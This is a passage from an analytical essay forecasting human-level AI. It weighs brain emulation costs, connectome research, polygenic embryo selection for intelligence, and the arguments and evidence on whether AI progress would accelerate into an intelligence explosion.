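| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
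| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 9 | The location of protein complexes in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The earlier year in each range assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, and the later year every 6.4 years. With a budget of $1 billion, the dates are 11 and 19 years earlier, respectively. That puts level 5 in 2049 even on the slower trend, which fits the roadmap's conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that level is enough.

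Actual prices have fallen faster than the slow trend predicted but more slowly than the fast one. In 2020, $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on the $10,000 chip that Carlsmith describes. The fast trend had predicted 100 times as much by 2019, while the slow trend had predicted that $1 million would not buy 10¹⁶ until about 2029.

The dates for level 10 aren't believable on either trend. Even if each operation erased only one bit and used Landauer's minimum energy, 10⁴³ operations per second would take more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Ordinary computers will therefore never run a brain emulation if it has to track every molecule.

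Level 4 is within reach of existing hardware, though memory is a tighter limit than speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found that the main hardware obstacles for mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the connections between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so a level 4 human brain would fill nearly 28,000 of them. A large AI company could afford that many, but it would have no human connectome (a complete map of neurons and their connections) to load into them.

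### A worm with 300 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 300 neurons. A team published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons through printed micrographs with colored pens. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and combines data from several worms. Researchers have since made about ten more worm connectomes, but nobody has fully emulated the worm. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons describes critics who ask how anyone can hope to copy a bigger brain.

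The best attempts reproduce a few behaviors. OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but its main model sends signals from the nervous system to the body without any feedback from the senses. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes that feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in a body with 96 muscles, and its virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical as a real one does. Its developers could check only five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of the whole network resembled that of real worms. BAAIWorm does not reproduce other behaviors of real worms, such as sleeping, searching for lost food and learning which smells to avoid.

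The map was not enough partly because signals don't always follow it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 chemicals of one such kind, called neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them.

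Researchers also have only partial recordings of the worm's neural activity, covering at most about half of its neurons at once and typically lasting a few minutes. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict the animals' neural activity for about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Researchers' failure to build a digital worm in forty years is a bad sign, but it reflects a small effort with tools that arrived late. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Researchers couldn't use light to activate chosen neurons in worms until 2005. Still, the attempts so far show that a wiring diagram isn't enough, even with a computer far faster than necessary.

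### From flies to mice

The first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a very simple simulation that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from it. They gave every neuron the same settings and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, found by trial and error. The model still reproduced parts of the feeding and grooming circuits, so in flies the wiring alone determines quite a lot.

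In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body with 87 joints. The simulated fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that much of this behavior didn't come from the connectome. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model steers them through a handful of neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000 that carry commands to the body. Eon's team set by hand how strongly those neurons affect movement. Visual signals reach the brain model but hardly influence the fly's behavior, and the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

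Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such a demonstration can be. They connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. The trained network could produce the walking no matter which brain it was attached to, so realistic movement is poor evidence that the brain model is right.

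Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behavior, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. By this standard, Eon's fly is at best a partial emulation, and Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly.

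Better data are arriving quickly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord links the brain to the muscles, so modelers can start to replace hand-set controls with real wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that researchers could emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, and that such a project would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

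Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, fewer than a fly has, but 523 million synapses. Human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. Supercomputers have run networks of roughly human size, mainly to test the hardware, but with simplified neurons and without a real human wiring diagram. None of this work has reproduced the behavior of a whole mouse or person. Eon wants to emulate a mouse next, and M2now's *Flies In The Machine* reports that the company is still collecting the data it needs to try.

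Past forecasts for simulating mammalian brains have been far too optimistic. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate a rodent brain, promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

### What a human scan would cost

The worm's original connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, while recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost about $100. Mineault puts the human proofreading of the 2024 fly connectome at 33 person-years. If costs and labor simply rose with the number of neurons, larger brains would require the following:

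| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron | Proofreading at the fly's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | 33 person-years |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | 16,500 person-years |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | 20 million person-years |

The figure for the mouse is close to an estimate made by a different method. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research foundation, of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years.

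The $8.6 trillion estimate is probably too low for a human brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but 3,000 times the volume, and microscopes have to image the whole volume. Multiplying Wellcome's estimate for a mouse brain by 3,000 gives a cost of $22 trillion to $64 trillion and 300,000 years of work for one microscope. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes), though compression can shrink such data up to 128-fold.

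Suppose someone scans a human brain once the price falls to $1 billion. If it costs *C* dollars today, it has to fall each year by this fraction to get there in *t* years:

1 − (10⁹/*C*)^(1/*t*)

| Scan for $1 billion by | If it costs $8.6 trillion today | If it costs $64 trillion today |
|---|---|---|
| 2086 | 14% a year | 17% a year |
| 2146 | 7% a year | 9% a year |
| 2226 | 4% a year | 5% a year |

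The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, an average of about 12% a year. At that pace, a human scan would cost $1 billion in about 2095 on the lower starting figure and 2110 on the higher one. A government willing to pay $100 billion could have it 35 years sooner. A scan by 2086 would therefore require either faster progress than in the past or a sponsor willing to pay much more than $1 billion. A scan by 2146 would be possible even if progress slowed considerably.

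These dates depend on a trend measured in a worm, a fly and a baby fish also holding for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. But there is little reason to expect a physical barrier. Preserved tissue doesn't change, so researchers can image it for as long as they like, with as many microscopes as they can buy.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the delay before it acts, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Electron microscopes also show very little of the brain's chemistry. Nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs.

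In a small, transparent animal, researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording the living brain before they scan it. One recent dataset combines the neural activity and the wiring of the same zebrafish larva. That won't work for people, because physical limits make it extremely hard to record every neuron in a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose using small animals to learn rules that predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to scans of mammals. Expansion microscopy could supply the molecular information. It swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it preserves labels that mark particular proteins.

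The plan depends on rules found in flies and fish also holding in people. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in the fly, while much of what the mammalian cortex does is learned. Eon's fly model can't learn, but a human emulation would have to keep learning, since a worker who formed no new memories couldn't do most jobs.

People also disagree about whether anyone can copy a brain without understanding it. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* argues for working out how the brain functions first, because only then would people recognize that a scan had missed something essential. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires *some* functional understanding, at least to decide which data matter, but far less than a full theory of the mind. Research on the worm supports the pessimists, because its modelers had the whole wiring diagram for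 decades before experiments revealed how much signaling happens outside it.

An emulation only has to be approximate, but some details have to be right. If the balance between excitatory and inhibitory neurons were slightly off everywhere, the emulation's activity might be more like a seizure than normal thought, and engineers would have to search billions of settings for the mistake.

### Whether emulation is still a separate route

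Someone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could probably build something simpler first. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that AI based on the brain's principles would arrive before emulation or, at the latest, at almost the same time. This doesn't weaken the case for human-level AI in the long run, because neuroscience could lead to AI that uses the brain's learning methods and matches human ability even if nobody ever finished an emulation.

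*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further and argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. They would matter mainly if a worldwide moratorium stopped other AI long enough for emulation to mature. A long stall in AI research would have much the same effect. So the important number for the long-run claim is the chance that emulation succeeds if ordinary AI doesn't.

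AI already does much of the work of mapping brains. HHMI, the American medical institute behind several of the fly connectomes, cites an earlier estimate that tracing every neuron in a fly's brain by hand would take 5,000 person-years. With AI doing the first tracing, the 2024 connectome took 33 person-years of proofreading, about 150 times less. Further savings could be just as important, because proofreading makes up more than 95% of Wellcome's cost estimate for the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest methods make at most about a tenth as many errors of key kinds, which brings proofreading costs down to roughly those of imaging.

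If that held for a whole human brain, a scan would cost $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion today, instead of up to $64 trillion. If prices kept falling at the historical 12% a year, the cost would reach $1 billion in the early 2080s. But Januszewski and Jain write that checking and labeling a fly's brain still takes years of human effort, and that modeling the human brain remains out of reach.

AI can help less with the physical work, since someone still has to slice the tissue and run the microscopes. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, leads a $19 million effort to make fast imaging more widely available, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Imaging one mouse brain would cost more than ten times as much.

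The specialized programs that trace neurons already exist and would still be available if progress in general AI stalled, so in that sense emulation remains a backup. But working out what each neuron does is harder, and AI that could do it quickly would have to be very good at science. If such AI existed, human-level AI would probably arrive soon whether or not anyone copied a brain. Without it, people would have to solve the problem themselves, which they haven't yet done for a worm.

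This makes emulation less useful as a second chance. In the earlier example, software had a 50% chance of reaching human level by some date and emulation a 30% chance. Suppose emulation's 30% is the average of a 45% chance if software succeeds and a 15% chance if it fails. Emulation then adds only 7.5 percentage points to the total, half what it would add if the two were independent. It probably adds even less by 2086, when a human scan may only just have become affordable. By 2146, and certainly by 2226, neuroscientists would have had decades to study such scans and find out what they were missing.

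## Smarter researchers: genetic enhancement

The last route in the long-run claim is for parents to use genetic technology to have more intelligent children, some of whom would become researchers. Even with a perfect brain scan, neuroscientists might fail to work out what the scan leaves out, but their odds would improve if more of them were exceptionally bright. The same is true of people who work on chips or learning algorithms. This route is indirect, but it could speed up every field at once.

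Embryo selection is the form of genetic enhancement closest to practice. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and implant the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) concluded in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that this would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

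### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Adding up the effects of the variants a person carries gives a polygenic score, which predicts that person's IQ. The expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, compared with picking one at random, is:

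gain = *i*(*n*) × σ*r*/√2

Here σ is the standard deviation of IQ, which is 15 points. The correlation between the score and IQ is *r*, so *r*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by √2 because only about half of the variance in scores occurs between siblings. Finally, *i*(*n*) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws exceeds the average, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

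If a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ (*r* ≈ 0.32), predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 3.35 points among siblings. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos then gains 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 points.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain more than twice as large. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their results, reports an average gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos, based on a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. In the formula, that standard deviation corresponds to a score that explains half the variance in IQ. The table below compares this score with two weaker ones.

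| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 4.3% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

Repeating selection over several generations raises IQ much more than choosing from more embryos at once. If each generation chose the best of ten embryos and gained 11.5 IQ points, five generations would add 58 points and ten would add 115. The true totals would be lower because selection gradually uses up genetic variation. Still, this reasoning led Bostrom to the possibility of a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, as summarized in *SRG 4*, another installment of the online reading group on his book.

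### What real scores deliver

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, tested the idea with an existing polygenic score, which explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. The researchers paired the men's genomes at random, simulated embryos for each pair, and selected the embryo with the best score. The average gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, a typical number for one round of IVF.

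So the two papers differ little in method. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain from a very good score, while Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain from the best score available at the time. Karavani and colleagues slightly understate the benefit of large numbers of embryos. They use a rough formula that puts the gain from 1,000 embryos at 1.7 times the gain from ten, but the exact ratio is 2.1.

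An individual couple can't count on getting the average result. Karavani and colleagues calculate that even if a prediction captured all the genetic influence on IQ, a child's actual IQ could still be 13 to 19 points above or below it. They also found that in real families with up to 20 grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families, even though height scores are far more accurate than IQ scores. This uncertainty matters a lot to parents paying for a test, but much less to a forecast of scientific progress, because luck averages out over thousands of children.

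Losses during IVF also reduce the average gain. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and then the parents have to use the second best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modeled these losses with data from two groups of patients. Selecting from ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 would in theory gain 3 IQ points, but the expected gains for the two groups were only 0.39 and 0.68 points once losses were included.

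Polygenic scores have improved since then. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, followed 10,000 white British children and found that a polygenic score explained 12% of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood, and 15% of the variance in a common factor based on tests at different ages. If those figures held between siblings, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points.

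They may not hold. As *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, some early scores picked up variants that are simply common in well-off families. Such a score can predict that one family's children will do better than another's, but it can't help a couple choose between their own embryos. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the sibling with the higher score also does better. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses family comparisons to argue that even an ideal score would explain only 14% of the variance, which caps the gain from ten embryos at about 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the cap at 9. Either way, a gain of 11.5 points looks out of reach for a couple with ten embryos.

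Companies already sell these predictions. Nucleus Genomics offers them for intelligence, height, eye color and about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). The company projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest over a random embryo would gain about half that, or 7 points. Even that gain would require a score that explains about 19% of the variance, more than Lin and Plomin found.

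Nobody can check such projections against adult lives yet. The first baby chosen by weighing scores for several traits was born in mid-2020.

### How the gains could get larger

A gain of 5 points per child won't transform science. Larger gains would take more embryos, more rounds of selection, or direct changes to the DNA.

The number of embryos a couple can choose from is limited by the number of eggs. Doctors can't safely collect many more per cycle than they do now, so scientists are trying to grow eggs from stem cells, which they can make from skin cells. A couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that this would add 15 to 30 points in practice. That seems too high for IQ with current genetic scores, since the best of 500 embryos would gain about 12 points if the score explained 15% of the variance.

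Most of the progress has been in mice and rats. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of the technology, describes the first human egg cells grown in a laboratory but says they were years from use in reproduction. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first live birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells by 2033, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

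The same cells would make a far more powerful method possible. Shulman first described iterated embryo selection in 2009. It works like this:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant an embryo.

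Ten generations of selection would then fit into about five years. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2013) called the same procedure "in vitro eugenics". No laboratory can yet reliably take human cells through the whole cycle even once. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses at a cost of $1 million to $100 million and says the method may not be feasible for decades. The children would be only distantly related to the people raising them, and the breeders would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

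Gene editing would skip the selection. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025) argues that 300 edits, guided by a million genomes with matching IQ scores, could give a child a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had. Babies with edited genes already exist, but current methods can't safely make more than a few different edits in an embryo. Editors would also have to know which variants affect IQ. A variant can predict IQ merely because people tend to inherit it along with the variant that has the effect. Such a variant is good enough for the scores used in selection, but editing it does nothing.

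An article in The New Atlantis calls iterated selection ridiculous even apart from its morality. Farmers can see which cows are biggest, so they can breed them without knowing which genes matter. An embryo's intelligence can't be observed, so a breeder would have to select by DNA alone. The known correlations between DNA and intelligence come from ordinary people and may not hold beyond the human range. The article also warns that variants that help stem cells thrive in a dish would accumulate over many rounds, and that some might cause cancer in an adult.

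The first part of this is too strong. Dairy breeders have chosen bulls by their DNA for years without understanding what most of the genes do. Selecting by genetic score also doesn't require new variants, because nobody alive carries more than a fraction of the favorable ones. Karavani and colleagues mention a very tall basketball player whose score for height was more than four standard deviations above the mean, so adding up small effects can still work well outside the usual range. But 115 IQ points is nearly eight standard deviations, and there are no data that far from the mean. The warning about cancer is harder to answer, because the only real test is to wait until the children have grown up.

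### Whether people would use it

Professional societies in medicine and genetics have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that promises of smarter children have divided scientists. Polygenic scores also work best for people who share the ancestry of the original studies' participants, who so far have mostly been of European ancestry.

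The ethical objections go beyond accuracy. The New Atlantis argues that selection turns a child into an object designed to suit its parents, when it should be a gift they love unconditionally. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses the companies of pressing parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) raises concerns about families buying a genetic advantage that others can't afford. Defenders reply that parents already try to give their children advantages, and at least one prominent ethicist has argued that parents are obliged to select the best child they can.

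The moral argument affects the forecast mainly by changing how many people use the technology. In surveys cited by *Iterated embryo selection*, only 13% to 28% of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Far more people approve of screening to prevent disease. In a 2024 American survey, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, 81% approved of screening for cancer risk. Parents who choose embryos mainly for health will give up some of the possible gain in IQ.

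Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically. The comparison is only partly convincing, because IVF gave infertile couples a child they couldn't otherwise have had, while embryo selection offers a fertile couple perhaps 5 IQ points in return for hormone injections, surgery to collect the eggs and a large bill. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than about 10% of Americans would ever use it. Growing eggs from skin cells would remove the surgery, so uptake probably depends on that breakthrough, as the size of the gains does.

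Law is a weaker barrier than it may seem, at least in the United States. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) calls embryo selection there dangerously underregulated. The New Atlantis says American regulators could block laboratory-grown eggs until somebody proved them safe, but probably couldn't forbid their use for breeding after that. Bostrom expected some countries to ban iterated selection on moral or religious grounds. He also expected many reluctant parents to join in later so that their children wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

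### A generation at a time

A child selected as an embryo in 2027 will start doing research in about 2052. Embryo selection therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of human-level AI before 2050, however well it works.

The 200 years to 2226 span about eight generations of 25 years, but the first selected children would take one of those generations to grow up. The second selected generation could be doing research by 2086, the fourth by 2146 and the seventh by 2226. If each generation gained 5 points, the average gain would be 10 points for the second, 20 for the fourth and 35 for the seventh. These totals apply only to families who select in every generation and marry into other families who do the same.

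Iterated selection shortens the time needed to breed many generations, but the resulting children must still grow up. If the first were born in 2045, they would begin research around 2070. Cautious governments might also want to see the first children reach adulthood before allowing thousands more, in which case the first large group would begin research in the 2090s.

Brighter researchers could in turn improve the genetic technology and produce still brighter ones. But each turn of that loop takes about 25 years.

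### How much sooner AI would arrive

Research cited in *SRG 4* found that test scores predict later careers even among the top 1% of students in quantitative ability, so extra intelligence seems to help even at that level. But nobody knows how much scientific progress a given increase in IQ would produce.

One crude measure is the share of people with an IQ above 145, about one in 740. If a tenth of all children gained 5 points, there would be 18% more such people. If the same tenth gained 12 or 13 points, roughly the gain from selecting among 500 embryos using current polygenic scores, there would be twice as many.

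Suppose this doubled the effective amount of AI research from 2052 onward. This assumption is generous, because the new researchers would take decades to replace the old ones. If human-level AI needed another 100 years of work at today's level of effort, it would arrive in 2089 instead of 2126. If it needed only 40 years of work, it would arrive in 2059 instead of 2066.

Davidson's method, which doesn't require knowing how much work remains, gives smaller effects. The table uses a first-year chance of 1 in 300, as before, and an AI workforce that stops growing in 2026.

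| Effective research workforce | By 2086 | By 2146 | By 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2026 level | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Doubles once, in 2052 | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Doubles in 2052 and every 25 years after that | 11% | 18% | 25% |

A single improvement adds two or three percentage points. Only a gain that continues over generations makes a large difference, mostly after 2086. Such a gain would help counter two of the long-run problems for research, a shrinking population and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

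Both calculations treat a brighter scientist as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If McCarthy was right that AI needed a few Newtons and Einsteins, this assumption could badly understate the effect of enhancement, because no number of average physicists could replace an Einstein. It could also overstate the effect, because many experiments, including large AI training runs, take a long time no matter who runs them.

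Genetic enhancement can't help researchers build human-level AI if that AI arrives before the enhanced children grow up. The child selected in 2027 would be 23 in 2050, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and still in primary school in the mid-2030s, where prediction markets now center. Enhancement therefore affects the long-run claim only if machine learning stalls for decades. It would still be slow in that case, but unlike a second attempt at emulation, it wouldn't require anyone to guess which approach to AI will work.

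## From human-level AI to superintelligence

The long-run claim has a separate deadline for superintelligence, 2146, so a forecast of human-level AI covers only part of the claim. If human-level AI arrived in 2100, for example, superintelligence would have to follow within 46 years to meet the deadline.

The best-known reason to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

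Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That forecast failed, but his argument is about what happens once such a machine exists, so the failure doesn't test it. The argument assumes a machine that already surpasses every human, so Chalmers adds the earlier step from human-level AI to such a machine. His *extension premise* is that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and his *amplification premise* is that this will lead to AI far above the human level. He expects each step to take decades at most, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it, and he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable.

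### Past the human level

Chalmers supports the extension premise by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI by an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce a genius. If a learning algorithm produces human-level AI, however, programmers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. It would be a strange coincidence if these improvements stopped working at exactly the human level.

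Learning from people doesn't limit an AI system to what people can do. Today's systems learn largely from human writing, which a skeptic might cite as a reason for progress to stop at human level, but AI systems have already proved conjectures that no human had proved.

Brain emulation is the main exception. Beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it a more accurate copy but not a smarter one. Chalmers expects emulation to help anyway, because engineers could run the copies faster, modify them, or use them to learn how the brain works. Still, going beyond human level would probably take longer if the first human-level AI came from emulation rather than machine learning.

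The length of this step also depends on the definition of human-level AI. Chalmers requires only the intelligence of an average human, so the step includes the whole distance from an average person to someone like Einstein. A machine that met the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would already do every task better than human workers, so little of this step would remain.

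### Far past it

The amplification premise is harder to support, because it requires many successive improvements. Chalmers relies on a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. Then 49 generations are enough, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. At one generation a year, that takes about 49 years.

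Faster hardware could shorten this a lot, as the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985. Suppose human-level AI systems need two years of work to double the speed of computers. On the new computers, the same work takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. If each doubling of speed also brought a 10% gain in intelligence, all 49 generations would fit into those four years. Physics wouldn't allow 49 doublings of speed, but if speed stopped rising after ten, the other 39 generations would still take only about a month together.

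The weak point is the assumption that designing machines is only thinking. Someone still has to build the factories that make faster chips, which takes years however fast the designers think.

Developers can also copy AI systems that do research, which they can't do with human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI systems of a given ability that developers can run grows about 25-fold a year. More chips account for a factor of 2.5, and more efficient use of them for a factor of ten. Human research effort, by comparison, grows by about 4% a year.

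None of this produces superintelligence if the proportionality thesis fails badly enough. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this possibility as an objection, and Chalmers replied that the formal argument excludes it, because each machine in the series must by definition exceed its designer by at least a fixed amount. That leaves open whether people and machines could build such a series.

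A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered what may be a parody of Good's argument. If a superteacher were trained to surpass all existing teachers, they could train even better ones, since training teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this, because pupils' brains have limits and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Good's argument has the same form, so it needs evidence that designing machines differs from teaching in these respects.

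### When progress speeds itself up

The relevant evidence is how much improvement a given amount of research produces. Suppose the hardware stays fixed, and let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. Doubling *A* then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation for research progress, *r* equals 1/(1 − φ).

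As long as people do the research, the number of researchers depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, the number of researchers grows in proportion to *A* itself, and Jones's equation becomes:

*dA*/*dt* = δ*A*^(1 + φ), where φ = 1 − 1/*r*

Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for these two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

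| Return on research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 25 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 54 years |
| 0.5 | 200% | 1,023 years |

A return slightly below 1 rules out an explosion but not a large improvement. At 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times more efficient within 25 years, which is fast enough for a forecast that runs to 2146, but at 0.5 the improvement is too slow. The return could also change over time. A return above 1 must eventually fall, because if it stayed constant, efficiency would become infinite in a finite time.

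A thousandfold gain in efficiency does not make an AI a thousand times as intelligent, and nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. On the other hand, the table assumes fixed hardware, so it leaves out any improvement in chips.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same 1.0006 neutrons per neutron. Waiting for new chip factories is a similar delay in AI, which AI systems can avoid if they can keep improving through better software alone.

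### Estimates of the return

Researchers have estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The data on research effort and the resulting progress are also poor. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from these estimates a roughly even chance that progress would accelerate if AI were improving its own software.

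New evidence arrived in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses it to reassess each part of the feedback loop:

- *Better AI supplies more research labor.* This link now looks much stronger to Davidson than before. Capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress, yet the amount of useful labor from AI grew far more than Davidson would have expected from that.
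- *More labor adds to the total research effort.* Research also needs experiments, which use computing power. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed although training compute didn't grow any faster, which counts against the most extreme view that labor is useless without more computing power. But computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, so Davidson considers this link only slightly stronger.
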